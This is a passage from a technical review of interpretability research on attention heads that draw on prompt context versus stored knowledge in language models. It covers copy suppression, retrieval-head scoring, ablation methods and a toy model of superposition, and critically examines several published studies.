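Despite these results, at least some memory heads appear to recall facts. Kahardipraja and colleagues identified parametric heads using questions with no passage, so there was no context answer to suppress, and a head could score only by supporting the correct answer. Moving these heads' outputs to another prompt also transferred Steinbeck's birthplace, which a head that only suppressed copying could not have supplied.

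Head 15.7 in Pythia-1.4b, the memory head from the 2023 study by Yu and colleagues, is harder to classify. Reversing its output made the model choose the city in the prompt far more often. This would happen whether the head normally recalls capitals or normally suppresses copying, since reversing the output of a head that suppresses copying makes it promote copying. The place names that Yu and colleagues found in the head's weights don't show which explanation is right, because the head can make those words more or less likely depending on its input.

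Head 20.18 in Pythia-6.9B, studied by Campregher and colleagues, has weights that translate into words about places and languages, much like those of head 15.7. It is also one of the three heads that, when amplified, made the model worse at repeating true statements. The researchers amplified the three together, so the effect of head 20.18 alone is unknown, but a readable geographical vocabulary does not guarantee that a head recalls geography.

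The simplest test for head 15.7 would be to put the correct capital in the prompt and amplify the head. Amplifying it should make the correct answer more likely if the head recalls the capital, and less likely if it is a copy suppressor.

### When the average is zero

A score averaged over a whole dataset can also miss a head altogether. Campregher and colleagues grouped the prompts by type of answer and recalculated each head's push on the false answer minus its push on the true one. Head 24.5 in Pythia-6.9B pushed the false answer more when the answer was a location and the true answer more when it was a language. Its score averaged 0.03 over the whole dataset, with a standard deviation of 0.78 across prompts. Head 18.10's score also changed sign between categories and averaged 0.00.

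A ranking by average score would put both heads with those that do nothing. The invented head B described earlier would rank there too, but for a different reason. It raises both answers on the same prompt, while head 24.5 favours one answer on some prompts and the other answer on others. Researchers could detect B by measuring its push on each answer separately, but they would detect head 24.5 only by looking at how its score varies across prompts.

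In GPT-2 small, by contrast, the influential heads changed in strength between categories but stayed on the same side. The researchers suspect that heads become more specialised as models grow. But they tested only one model from each of two families, so they cannot separate the effect of size from other differences between the models.

### Gradient scores and path patching

Two scores meant to measure the same thing can select different heads. Jin and colleagues scored heads using gradients and path patching, which replaces one head's output with its output on an altered prompt while the other heads stay fixed. They then pruned heads according to each score. The table shows the share of answers on the world capitals dataset that came from the intended source.

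| Model | Intended source | No pruning | Gradient score | Path patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Memory | 59.2% | 72.4% | 97.9% |
| | Context | 40.8% | 49.0% | 68.9% |
| GPT-J | Memory | 37.5% | 67.9% | 93.3% |
| | Context | 62.5% | 88.3% | 99.3% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Memory | 46.3% | 81.0% | 98.1% |
| | Context | 53.7% | 63.2% | 97.4% |

When the aim was to make GPT-2 XL answer from memory, pruning by gradient score also led to 17.8% of answers matching neither the context nor the model's memory, compared with 1.5% after pruning by path patching. On a different set of questions, about official languages, pruning by gradient score left the share of memory answers almost unchanged, whereas pruning by path patching raised it by 32 points.

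Jin and colleagues blame interference from other heads, but the formula also loses the sign of a head's effect, because it takes the absolute value of the head's output multiplied by the gradient. Suppose two heads in the same layer write exactly opposite vectors, so that one adds 1.1 to Rome and the other subtracts 1.1. Both get the same gradient score, even though one copies the context answer and the other suppresses it. Path patching keeps the sign and gives them opposite scores, which matters to anyone choosing heads to delete.

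The comparison is limited evidence about labels. Jin and colleagues tuned the share of heads to prune separately for each method, so the difference between the two columns may reflect how many heads were pruned as well as which ones. The test also favours path patching, because path patching measures how far a head changes one answer's lead over the other, and the experiment then counts which answer wins. A score can predict that result well without showing how the head produces it.

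### Where a head reads and what it writes

Research on retrieval heads, like the conflict studies, looks for heads that bring in information from the prompt. Models use retrieval heads to find a detail in a long text. The standard test is to hide a sentence, called the needle, in thousands of tokens of unrelated text and ask the model a question about it. Wu and colleagues introduced the best-known score. A head earns credit each time the model produces a token of the answer while the head attends most to an identical token in the needle.

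Scoring a head by whether the token it attends to matches the answer works when the model copies the answer word for word. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) points out that this method misses heads that read one thing and write another. In the paper's example, a head reads "Eiffel Tower" in the needle and raises the score of the correct answer, "Yuki". The attended token does not match the answer, so the head's score does not reflect this contribution. The top head's score under this method fell from 0.97 on a literal test to 0.03 on NoLiMa, a benchmark whose questions require inference from the needle.

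Their alternative starts from the push on the answer and divides it among the tokens that the head reads. In the notation used earlier, the contribution of the token at position $j$ to the answer $y$ is

$$\phi_j = a_{ij}\,(x_j W_V W_O)\cdot u_y$$

A head's score is the contribution from the needle minus the contribution expected from an equally long stretch of the other text, averaged over correctly answered questions:

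$$S = \text{average}\left[\sum_{j \in \text{needle}} \phi_j \;-\; \frac{n}{N-n}\sum_{j \notin \text{needle}} \phi_j\right]$$

Here $n$ is the length of the needle and $N$ is the number of tokens available to the head. Suppose, with made-up values, that a needle of 12 tokens contributes 4.7 to the answer's logit and the other 2,988 tokens contribute 58.3. Scaling 58.3 down to 12 tokens gives about 0.23, and subtracting that from 4.7 gives the head a score of about 4.5. Attention weight alone would be misleading, because a head may give a token 30% of its attention and write nothing relevant, or give it 8% and add 1.3 to the answer's logit.

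Gema and colleagues tested the scores on six models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and OLMo-3.1 families. They ablated a head by replacing its query with an average query, so that what the head attended to no longer depended on the question. An appendix describes setting the queries to zero, which has a similar effect. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B on NoLiMa, measured by ROUGE-L, which scores the overlap between the output and the correct answer.

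| Heads ablated | Chosen by logit contribution | Chosen by attention, literal test | Chosen by attention, NoLiMa |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.401 | 0.401 | 0.401 |
| 5 | 0.321 | 0.406 | 0.428 |
| 50 | 0.000 | 0.292 | 0.337 |

Removing random heads left the score between 0.358 and 0.402. The logit-contribution heads were therefore essential to this task, while the model could do without many of the heads selected by attention score. Removing 50 logit-contribution heads brought performance close to zero in five of the six models and to 0.077 in Qwen3-32B.

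Measuring what heads write explains at most part of the advantage. The two methods differ in several ways, so Gema and colleagues also tested a version of their score that differs only in replacing $\phi_j$ with the attention weight, which measures where a head reads. On Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3.1-32B, this version did about as well as the full score. On Gemma-3-27B it did better. Removing the 20 heads it ranked highest cut performance to 0.118, compared with 0.369 for the full score's top 20.

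The effect of removing heads also depends on the task. Removing 50 heads chosen by logit contribution from Qwen3-8B cut accuracy on MuSiQue, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs, from 0.55 to 0.08. But in the Gemma-3 and OLMo-3.1 models, removing heads chosen by attention hurt MuSiQue performance more than removing those chosen by logit contribution. On another benchmark, BABILong, three of the models did slightly better after the attention-chosen heads were removed.

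Gema and colleagues tested whether a more direct causal measure would find the same heads. They took one head's output from a run with the needle, inserted it into a run without the needle, and measured how much of the correct answer's lead returned. The ten heads with the strongest effect included only two of the top ten by logit contribution in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B. This is more overlap than chance would produce in models with hundreds of heads, but most of the heads on the two lists differ. The researchers suggest treating the selected heads as a group that matters collectively. If so, a head's rank does not show that the model depends on that individual head.

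Removing the logit-contribution heads left arithmetic and recall of well-known facts near their normal levels. This gives the context label some support, since the model does not seem to need these heads for everything it does. However, these tests used separate questions with no conflicting passage, and a head may contribute to recalling easy facts even if the model can recall them without it.

A negative score is harder to interpret because it can have two causes. Gema and colleagues treat the lowest-scoring heads as ones that raise the correct answer because of tokens outside the needle. They removed 50 of these heads and found almost no loss, which they take as evidence that removing arbitrary heads that raise the answer is not enough to destroy retrieval. But under their own derivation, a head could also score negatively by reading the needle and lowering the answer, as a copy suppressor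 would. If many of the 50 were suppressors, removing them should not hurt retrieval, and the control would be less informative.

### What replaces the head's output

The ranking of heads can also depend on the kind of ablation. Li and Janson's figures, given earlier, show that replacing outputs with zeros, averages or outputs from other prompts causes very different amounts of damage, but those ratios compare the size of the loss, not the order of the heads. None of the three studies that labelled context and memory heads ranked the same heads under all three replacements, so their results don't show how often the order would change.

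The ranking of two heads can depend on the ablation method. Suppose one head adds 1.0 to "Paris" on every prompt, and another adds 0.8 to "Paris" only when the prompt mentions France. On a prompt about France, zero ablation ranks the first head higher. Mean ablation over prompts about many countries gives the first head a score of zero, because its average output also adds 1.0 to "Paris", and gives the second a score of nearly 0.8. Replacing each head's output with its output on a prompt about Poland gives much the same result. Zero ablation therefore understates the importance of the second head, which is the one that responds to France, relative to the first.

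To tell recall from copy suppression, it is most useful to replace a head's output with one from a carefully chosen prompt. For example, the original prompt might give Rome as the capital of France. A recall head would read "France" and raise the logit for "Paris", while a copy-suppression head would read "Rome" and lower the logit for "Rome". We can predict from these descriptions how replacing each head's output should change Paris's lead over Rome.

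| Replacement output | Head that recalls Paris | Head that suppresses Rome |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | Lead falls | Lead falls |
| From a prompt with Madrid in place of Rome | No change | Lead falls |
| From a prompt with Poland in place of France | Lead falls | No change |

Both heads look like memory heads under zero ablation. The other two replacements distinguish them, as long as the model still tends to copy the city in the altered prompt, because that tendency triggers the suppression.

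This also means two published definitions of a memory head should give different results for heads such as 10.7. Ortu and colleagues' difference in pushes ranks head 10.7 among the heads that most strongly support the true answer. The altered prompt in Jin and colleagues' memory score still contains the false capital, so a copy suppressor would keep suppressing it and score close to zero.

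## Can one head draw on both the prompt and stored knowledge?

A head can draw on both sources in two ways. It can raise both Rome and Paris on a single prompt, like the invented head B. Or it can favour the context answer on some prompts and the memory answer on others, like head 24.5 in Pythia-6.9B. Either behaviour would count against an exclusive label.

Li and colleagues use one term for both behaviours, which this article calls context-memory superposition. Their abstract defines it as influential heads that "simultaneously contribute to both memory and context". Later in the paper, they define it as roles that "depend on the inputs they receive". A head could fit either definition without fitting the other. It might copy Rome on one prompt and recall Paris on the next without ever doing both at once, or it might raise both answers in the same proportion on every prompt. (Interpretability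 researchers more often use "superposition" for something else, a network storing more features than it has dimensions.)

The experiments behind the labels don't rule out heads that do both. Jin and colleagues stopped the last token from attending to "France" or "Rome" in every head in a window of nine layers. The result shows that the model uses both words, but the same heads could be attending to both. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* interprets the labels from that study as a "dominant-function, not exclusive-function, distinction", which would allow a memory head to also do some copying.

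### Splitting a head's output by source

The most detailed evidence that one head can do two things at once comes from research on recall without conflict between the prompt and stored knowledge. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) mainly studied Pythia-2.8b in *Summing Up The Facts*, using prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". Each prompt has a subject (the Colosseum) and a relation ("is in the country of"), and the model has to supply the answer (Italy). The 106 prompts covered ten relations, and the correct answer was always among the model's ten top-scoring tokens.

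Chughtai and colleagues divided each head's push on the answer among the tokens it read, as Gema and colleagues later did for retrieval heads. They added up the push from the subject's tokens and the push from the relation's tokens, averaged each over all prompts with the same relation, and took the ratio:

$$r = \frac{\text{average push on the correct answer from subject tokens}}{\text{average push on the correct answer from relation tokens}}$$

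A head with $r$ above 10 is a subject head, and a head with $r$ below 1/10 is a relation head. The rest are mixed heads. A head's type is specific to one relation, so the same head could be mixed for sports and a subject or relation head for capitals.

Subject heads promote facts about the subject, even irrelevant ones. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", some of them promote "basketball". Relation heads promote many answers of the right kind, such as a long list of countries. In Pythia-2.8b, this list hardly depends on the subject. Replacing the outputs of the top five relation heads with their outputs for a different subject did not reduce performance on average.

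Mixed heads do both jobs in one pass. The table gives some examples, with heads written as layer and number.

| Head | Prompt | Answer | Push from subject | Push from relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22.15 | Michael Jordan plays the sport of | basketball | 0.40 | 1.03 |
| 22.15 | Tom Brady plays the sport of | football | 0.89 | 0.56 |
| 23.22 | The Colosseum is in the country of | Italy | 0.96 | 0.30 |
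| 26.8 | The Colosseum is in the country of | Italy | 0.96 | 0.11 |
| 26.8 | The Eiffel Tower is in the country of | France | 1.82 | 0.09 |

Most of head 22.15's effect on "basketball" comes from the relation, while most of its effect on "football" comes from the subject. Head 26.8 is borderline. Its ratio is about 9 for the Colosseum and about 21 for the Eiffel Tower, so it would change type if the researchers classified it separately on each prompt. They call the cut-offs somewhat arbitrary and the boundary of the mixed category "somewhat fuzzy".

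### How common mixed heads were

For each prompt, Chughtai and colleagues took the ten heads with the largest direct effect on the correct answer. Across the whole dataset, 37% of these were subject heads, 33% were relation heads and 30% were mixed heads. The split varied by relation. Seven of the top ten heads for sports were mixed, compared with four of the top ten for countries.

Mixed heads also supplied 27% of the correct answer's final logit, more than subject heads (18%) or relation heads (24%). Feed-forward blocks supplied 30%. These shares cover only the components that raised the logit and leave out several that lowered it.

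Removing the direct contribution of each type of head showed that the model depends on all three. For sports, removing the mixed heads' contribution raised the model's loss by 346%, while removing the subject heads' contribution raised it by only 17%. For questions about the main nutrient in a food, the subject heads had the larger effect, with a 191% increase compared with 69% for the mixed heads. The researchers also found all three types in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, though they examined only two relations in those models.

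The 30% figure depends on the ten-to-one cut-off. A stricter definition, such as requiring each source to supply at least a third of the push, would exclude head 26.8 on both prompts above and head 23.22 on the Colosseum prompt. The figure also covers only the ten most influential heads per prompt, so it doesn't show how many of the other thousand or so draw on both sources.

### Why "mixed" does not mean context plus memory

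The prompts don't contain an answer, so the results don't show that 30% of important heads combine context with memory. For example, "The Colosseum is in the country of" doesn't name a country, true or false. Chughtai and colleagues deliberately avoided questions that a model could answer by copying, such as which city the Sydney Opera House is in.

The relation's tokens are part of the prompt, but a model has to learn in training to associate "is in the country of" with Italy, France and Pakistan, just as it has to learn to associate the Colosseum with Italy. A mixed head therefore combines two pieces of stored knowledge, one cued by the subject and one by the relation. In a conflict between Rome and Paris, both pieces could support Paris, and the head would be a good memory head.

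The mechanism carries over to conflicts between the prompt and stored knowledge. A head's equations allow it to contribute usefully from two places at once, and mixed heads show that some heads in trained models do this.

The same research shows why information may not originate at the token a head reads. In the larger Pythia-6.9B, head 26.6 attends to the relation's tokens but still raises "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham. Chughtai and colleagues suspected that an earlier head had copied facts about the athlete onto the word "sport". To test this, they prevented the relation's tokens from attending to the subject, and head 26.6 then raised the same list of sports for every athlete.

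A similar test on mixed heads in Pythia-2.8b measured how highly the correct answer ranked in what each head took from the relation. It ranked lower in 11 of 18 cases, higher in three and the same in four. The reported average drop of 167 places is misleading, because about 95% of it comes from one head's failure to retrieve the Taj Mahal's location.

In the standard conflict prompt, "Rome" comes after "France", so by the later layers the vector at "Rome" may contain information about France. A head that attends only to "Rome" could use that information to raise the score for Paris. Splitting the head's output by source token would attribute that increase to the context answer's position, even though the knowledge came from training.

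### A toy model with one head for two jobs

Li and colleagues directly study how context and memory combine, but in a mathematical model, a transformer with two layers, one attention head per layer and no feed-forward blocks. Each token $w$ has an input vector $e_w$ and an output vector $u_w$, which is its column in the unembedding matrix. The vectors are random and high-dimensional, so any two are almost perpendicular.

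A matrix can therefore work as a lookup table. The matrix $u_{\text{Paris}}\, e_{\text{France}}^\top$ maps the vector for "France" to the vector that raises the model's score for "Paris", and maps any unrelated vector to nearly zero. Adding several such matrices stores several associations in the same weights with little interference.

The model has to learn two tasks:

- **Factual recall.** A sequence contains one subject, such as "France", among meaningless filler tokens, and ends with a special token $q$. The correct next token is the stored answer, "Paris".
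- **Induction.** The token $q$ appears early in the sequence, followed by some token $b$, and appears again at the end. The correct next token is $b$, which the model can find only by looking back at what followed $q$ the first time.

In ordinary text, $q$ could be the word "is". After "The capital of France is Rome. The capital of France is", induction gives "Rome" and recall gives "Paris".

In the first layer, on both tasks, each token attends to the one before it and adds a transformed copy of that token's vector to its own. The token after the first "is" therefore carries a tag, $e'_q$, that marks it as following "is".

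The second layer contains the head that matters for the labels. Li and colleagues combine its query and key matrices into $W_{KQ}$, which determines where it reads, and its value and output matrices into $W_{OV}$, which determines what it writes. They treat vectors as columns and set

$$W_{KQ} = C_1\, e'_q e_q^\top + C_2 \sum_{s} e_s e_q^\top$$

$$W_{OV} = C_3 \sum_{k} u_k e_k^\top + C_4 \sum_{s} u_{G(s)}\, e_s^\top$$

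Here $s$ runs over the subjects, $k$ runs over the filler tokens (which include $b$), and $G(s)$ is the stored answer for $s$. At the final "is", the head gives an attention score of $C_1$ to a token that follows an earlier "is" and a score of $C_2$ to any subject. It then copies a filler token with strength $C_3$ and turns a subject into its stored answer with strength $C_4$.

This construction solves both tasks perfectly with suitable constants. The head concentrates on the subject in a recall sequence, which has no earlier "is", and on the token to copy in an induction sequence, which has no subject. Someone who tested the head on only one task would call it a memory head if that task was recall and a context head if it was induction.

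### Which answer wins

A conflict sequence contains both a subject and an earlier "is" with a token after it. The softmax divides the head's attention in proportion to the exponential of each score, and the other tokens have scores of about zero. For a sequence of $T$ tokens, the total is

$$Z = e^{C_1} + e^{C_2} + (T-2)$$

and the head's pushes on the two answers are

$$\text{context answer: } \frac{C_3\, e^{C_1}}{Z} \qquad\qquad \text{memory answer: } \frac{C_4\, e^{C_2}}{Z}$$

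Both pushes are positive, so the head raises the two answers at the same time. Because they have the same denominator, the stored fact wins when

$$e^{C_1} C_3 < e^{C_2} C_4$$

and the context answer wins when the left side is larger.

Suppose $C_1 = 2$, $C_2 = C_3 = 1$ and $C_4 = 3$. The left side is 7.39 and the right side is 8.15, so the fact outweighs the context. Raising $C_1$ to 2.2 increases the left side to 9.03, and the context then outweighs the fact. The table gives the details for a sequence of 12 tokens.

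| | $C_1 = 2$ | $C_1 = 2.2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to the context answer | 36.7% | 41.5% |
| Attention to the subject | 13.5% | 12.5% |
| Push on the context answer | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| Push on the memory answer | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| Winner | Memory | Context |

A small shift in attention reverses which answer the head favours, while the output weights $C_3$ and $C_4$ stay the same. A score based on the difference between the two pushes would go from 0.04 in favour of memory to 0.04 in favour of context, changing the head's label. But the head does nearly the same thing in both cases, since neither push changes by more than 0.05. Attention weights would also be a poor guide to the label, because even when the stored fact gets the larger push, the head attends to the context answer almost three times as much as to the subject.

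The theory connects the two meanings of superposition in this way. If a head adds similar amounts to both answers, a slight change can switch which one it adds more to. A head that adds fifteen times as much to one answer as to the other would need a much larger change.

However, $C_1$ is part of the model's weights, and a trained model's weights are the same for every prompt. With fixed constants, the toy model gives the same kind of answer on every conflict sequence of this form. Li and colleagues say that the constants should vary between samples in practice, but the toy model assumes this variation without explaining it. The variation is plausible in a deeper network, where earlier layers affect the vectors that a head receives, so "Rome" may attract a little more attention in one prompt than in another.

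The equations allow the input alone to change the winner in another way, which Li and colleagues do not discuss. Suppose the sequence contains "is Rome" twice and "France" once. Both copies of "Rome" attract attention, so the left side doubles from 7.39 to 14.78 while the right side stays at 8.15. The context now wins without any change to the weights.

### Whether training produces such a head

Li and colleagues also claim that ordinary training can produce this second layer. They start with its weights at zero and train on both tasks, using gradient descent and the standard next-token prediction loss, and the argument needs only two steps.

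1. **The head learns what to write.** At first, the head attends equally to every token, so each token in a sequence becomes slightly associated with the correct answer. "France" appears consistently with "Paris", while the filler tokens vary, so the link from "France" to "Paris" ends up stronger than the links from filler. For the same reason, each token that serves as an induction answer becomes associated with itself.
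2. **The head learns where to read.** Some tokens now raise the correct answer more than others when the head reads them. The gradient increases attention to those tokens, which are the subject in recall and the token after the earlier "is" in induction.

This result arises because one head receives training signals from two tasks and can store both solutions in the same matrices, as the vectors barely interfere with each other.

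The proof assumes that the first layer already works perfectly and does not change, the unembedding matrix is frozen, and the vectors are exactly perpendicular. It also assumes that each fact appears once in the training data and that each filler token is the correct induction answer exactly once. It ignores positions, uses linear attention without a softmax, and takes large training steps. Even with these simplifications, the learned weights do not exactly match the constructed ones. The head also learns to attend to the token after a subject, because the first layer has copied information about the subject there. Li and colleagues call this a benign spurious correlation.

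The proof also starts with an attention weight of $1/T$ on each of the $T$ tokens, which is inconsistent with the stated model. A softmax would produce those weights from parameters initialized at zero, but the model's linear attention would give every token zero attention. The head would then output zero and the gradients for both matrices would be zero, so training would never change them.

Adding a softmax would probably fix this. The initial attention would then be uniform, as the proof requires. In the second step, each token's usefulness would be measured relative to the average, but the most useful tokens would still gain the most attention. The qualitative argument therefore seems sound, although the proposition does not follow from the model as written.

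### From the toy model to a large one

The biggest limitation is that the toy model has only one head in the layer that produces the answer, so that head has to do both copying and recall. A language model with hundreds of heads could use separate heads for the two, and the theory doesn't show which arrangement training would tend to produce. Li and colleagues write that standard training objectives encourage superposition, but their proof shows only that training can produce it when no other head is available.

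An obvious next step is to add a second head to the toy model, but starting both heads at zero would not settle the question. The two heads would receive the same updates, so they would stay identical and each would learn both jobs. Real models start from random weights, which lets heads diverge and possibly specialise.

The toy conflict also differs from the usual experiment because the token the model copies is always filler, never one of the stored answers. In a real conflict between Rome and Paris, both are capitals, and Rome is itself the stored answer for Italy. The toy head only raises the scores of answers, so it doesn't model copy suppressors such as head 10.7 in GPT-2 small.

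Li and colleagues cite one empirical result in support of the theory, Yu and colleagues' finding that models give the memory answer more often for facts that are common in the training data. A common fact could plausibly have a larger $C_4$, but the training result assumes that every fact appears once, so an effect of frequency does not follow from it. The effect is also less general than it first appeared. *Memory vs. Context?* found a clear relationship between a country's frequency and the use of memory in 17 of 31 models, and almost none in Qwen3-32B, the largest model tested. The researchers suggest that models trained on far more data may store even rare facts firmly, or that their estimate of word frequency may not match the actual training data. The first explanation fits the theory if $C_4$ is high for every fact, but the opposite result could fit just as easily.

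Filler text tests the toy model more sharply. More filler increases $Z$ and shrinks both pushes in the same proportion, so it should not change which answer wins. But in the experiments for *Memory vs. Context?*, inserting 128 tokens about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised context answers in Pythia-2.8b from 29% to 93%. The same kind of text reduced context answers by up to 28 points in some Qwen3 models and up to 39 points in some Ministral-3 models. These results concern whole models, so they do not rule out heads that combine context and memory, but they show that fixed strengths for copying and recall cannot explain how real models resolve conflicts.

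Direct evidence that heads in large models push both answers at once is harder to find. Li and colleagues removed heads in Gemma-2b and measured how the probability of each answer changed. For the four heads they list, removal always raised one answer and lowered the other, whereas removing a head like B would lower both. That pattern fits heads that favour one side at a time, and some of the four favoured different sides in different types of conflict. But it does not exclude simultaneous pushes, because probabilities must sum to one. If a head adds 2.0 to Rome and 0.5 to Paris, and no other answer is likely, removing it lowers the probability of Rome and raises that of Paris.

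Combining the two approaches would give a more direct test. On a conflict prompt, researchers could split each head's output by source token and measure its push on both answers, which gives four numbers:

| | Push on Paris | Push on Rome |
|---|---|---|
| From "France" | Recall | Usually small |
| From "Rome" | Possible leaked knowledge of France | Copying |

A head with large values for both recall and copying would draw on both sources at once. Blocking attention from "Rome" to "France" in earlier layers would show whether a push on Paris from the "Rome" position depends on information copied from "France". Researchers could then count how many heads recall, copy, do both or do neither, to see how often large models contain heads like the one in the toy model. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) proposes a similar count for two other subtasks in questions with several correct answers.

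## Does a head keep its label when the prompt changes?

A head can favour the context answer on one prompt and the memory answer on another. Head 24.5 in Pythia-6.9B did so when the answers changed from locations to languages. A longer argument for the false claim or a different way of asking the question can also affect which answer a head favours.

### Removing components on three kinds of prompt

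Li and colleagues wrote three prompts for each fact. The clean prompt is an unfinished sentence, such as "The name of the capital city of France is". The substitution prompt puts a false version of that sentence, completed with "Beijing", before the unfinished one. The coherent prompt follows the false claim with fluent sentences about Beijing as the heart of France before prompting for the capital.

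The researchers zeroed one component of a small Gemma model at a time, either a whole layer or just its attention block or feed-forward block, and measured how this changed the probability of the memory answer. They used only countries whose capital the model named correctly on the clean prompt, so the model had a memory answer in every case.

Removing almost any component made the memory answer less likely on clean prompts and more likely on coherent prompts, while the results on substitution prompts were mixed. Removing any one of six attention blocks or one feed-forward block made the memory answer more likely on all three kinds of prompt, but removing a whole layer did not have this effect for any of the 26 layers.

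The paper calls the model Gemma-2b and cites the report on Google's first Gemma models. But the model has 26 layers, which fits the later Gemma 2 2B, so the experiments probably used that one.

These counts are weaker evidence of changing roles than they seem. On coherent prompts the memory answer's average probability is only 0.03, so removing a block can lower it by at most 0.03 but could raise it by much more. On clean prompts the memory answer is already the model's first choice, so its probability has more room to fall. Any damage that makes the model less certain will therefore tend to lower the memory answer's probability on clean prompts and raise it on coherent ones, even if the removed block favours neither source.

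### Heads that reverse

The evidence from individual heads is harder to explain away. Li and colleagues ranked heads by how much zeroing each one raised the probability of the context answer on substitution prompts, then tested the top four on coherent prompts. The table shows how zeroing each head changed the probability of the two answers.

| Head removed | Context answer: substitution | Context answer: coherent | Memory answer: substitution | Memory answer: coherent |
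|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.0 | +0.18 | +0.04 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| 15.6 | +0.16 | +0.08 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| 9.3 | +0.13 | −0.17 | −0.08 | +0.09 |
| 13.5 | +0.11 | −0.13 | −0.03 | +0.07 |

The paper calls these four "context heads", the reverse of the usual meaning. On substitution prompts, removing any one of them makes the context answer more likely, so all four favour the memory answer when intact. On coherent prompts, heads 8.0 and 15.6 still favour the memory answer, but heads 9.3 and 13.5 favour the context answer.

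A general loss of certainty does not explain this reversal. The unmodified model gave the correct capital on only 15% of substitution prompts, so the context answer was probably ahead on both kinds of conflict prompt. Such a loss should then have lowered the context answer on both, but removing head 9.3 raised it by 0.13 on substitution prompts and lowered it by 0.17 on coherent ones.

Still, these are four heads from one model, tested on one topic, and the paper gives only their average effects. Two of the top four reversed, but that is weak evidence of how many of the model's other heads would.

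It is also unclear whether the heads themselves changed. Zeroing a head measures its total effect, including everything later components do with its output, and head 9.3 has more than a dozen layers after it. Suppose it always sends the last token the information that the question is about France. On a short prompt, later heads might use that information to retrieve "Paris". On a long passage about Beijing and France, they might use it to find the matching claim and copy "Beijing". Removing head 9.3 would then have opposite effects on the two prompts, even though the head did the same thing both times.

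Li and colleagues attribute the reversals to differences in what a head receives from earlier layers, and this leads them to their idea of superposition. Measuring the head's direct effect on both prompts would help to separate this explanation from the alternative, that later components use the head's output differently. The head's own output has changed if the direct effect also reverses, but if only the total effect reverses, the change lies in how later components use that output. In either case, deleting head 9.3 to favour the context answer would have the opposite effect on coherent prompts.

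The two kinds of conflict prompt differ in more than persuasiveness. In the paper's example, the substitution prompt mentions Beijing once, while the coherent prompt mentions it three times, is longer and has a question-and-answer format. Repetition alone can have a large effect on the answer. *Memory vs. Context?* reports that every Pythia model tested gave the context answer 85% to 97% of the time when the prompt stated the false claim twice instead of once. Head 9.3 may therefore be responding to the repeated city name rather than to the passage's argument.

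### New topics and longer passages

These reversals seem to conflict with the claim by Jin and colleagues that heads found on world capitals also work on other relations and on rewritten passages. Li and colleagues tested that claim on a wider range of topics. They used path patching on world capitals to find heads, pruned those heads to favour memory, and measured the share of correct answers on six topics. The table gives the percentages before and after pruning for Gemma and Llama 3 8B.

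| Topic | Gemma, substitution | Gemma, coherent | Llama 3, substitution | Llama 3, coherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World capitals | 15.1 → 64.3 | 1.1 → 88.1 | 16.8 → 94.1 | 0.0 → 92.4 |
| Official languages | 23.5 → 72.8 | 0.0 → 82.7 | 20.4 → 96.3 | 0.6 → 84.0 |
| Athletes' sports | 18.1 → 71.6 | 0.0 → 33.3 | 22.2 → 86.5 | 0.0 → 14.1 |
| Company headquarters | 0.7 → 22.4 | 0.0 → 30.6 | 1.4 → 55.3 | 1.8 → 9.4 |
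| Company founders | 2.7 → 10.8 | 0.0 → 19.5 | 3.3 → 48.9 | 0.0 → 30.6 |
| Book authors | 7.7 → 4.8 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 2.2 → 87.4 | 0.0 → 4.9 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the heads transfer only to closely related topics, such as from capitals to official languages but not to company headquarters. This conclusion fits Gemma better than Llama 3, where pruning the same heads raised the share of correct answers to substitution prompts on all six topics, including from 2.2% to 87.4% on book authors.

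In Llama 3, transfer fails mainly when the topic and the type of conflict both change. The heads work on new topics when the conflict is a single false sentence, and they work on long passages about capitals and languages. On long passages about other topics, accuracy is 31% or lower. Jin and colleagues tested rewritten passages only on capitals, where the method also works here, so they could not have seen this failure.

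Weaker recall also contributed to Gemma's low scores on book authors. Pruning reduced its accuracy on clean prompts about authors from 73.0% to 33.3%, so the pruned heads, or the zeros that replaced them, affected recall as well as the choice between sources.

The table shows the effect of removing a group of heads, and a group can be useful even if some of its heads are inconsistent. If ten heads favour the context answer on substitution prompts but three of them favour the memory answer on coherent prompts, removing all ten may still shift the model towards the memory answer on both kinds of prompt. Successful transfer therefore doesn't establish that each head kept its label.

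### Retrieval heads during generation

A head's activity can also change within a single answer. Wu and colleagues averaged each head's score on the needle test over many examples to produce a fixed list of retrieval heads. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same test and scoring rule but applies the rule to each generated token separately. A head is active at a given step if it attends most to the needle token that the model is copying.

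Lin and colleagues compared the active heads at each step with the top 20 on the fixed list. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The index ranges from 0, when the sets share no heads, to 1, when they are identical.

| Model | Average active heads per step | Heads active at least once | Overlap with fixed top 20 |
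|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.0 | 238 of 1,024 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.7 | 149 of 672 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.2 | 415 of 1,152 | 0.46 |
| Llama 2 13B | 6.2 | 172 of 1,600 | 0.21 |
| Phi-4-mini | 6.1 | 176 of 768 | 0.18 |

In Llama 3.1 8B, almost a quarter of all heads retrieved something at least once. Many of them must have done so rarely, because the measured spread of activity was equivalent to about 45 equally active heads. The set of active heads also changed considerably from one token to the next, with an average overlap of 0.28 between consecutive steps.

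The overlap with the fixed list is low partly because the two sets differ in size. Even if all 13 active heads were in the top 20, the overlap would be only 13/20, or 0.65. Since the two sets together contain at least 20 heads, an average overlap of 0.35 means at least seven of the 13 active heads were in the top 20 on average. The fixed list therefore covers more than half of the retrieval activity in Llama 3.1 8B.

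Lin and colleagues also extended the fixed list to 100 heads, about a tenth of the model, and the overlap fell to 0.124. Even if 13 active heads were all on that list, the overlap would be only 0.13, so by the same reasoning as before, at least 95% of the active heads must have been among the top 100. Lin and colleagues concluded that the active heads do not simply rotate within a slightly larger fixed pool, but this result looks much more like rotation within a fixed pool than they suggest.

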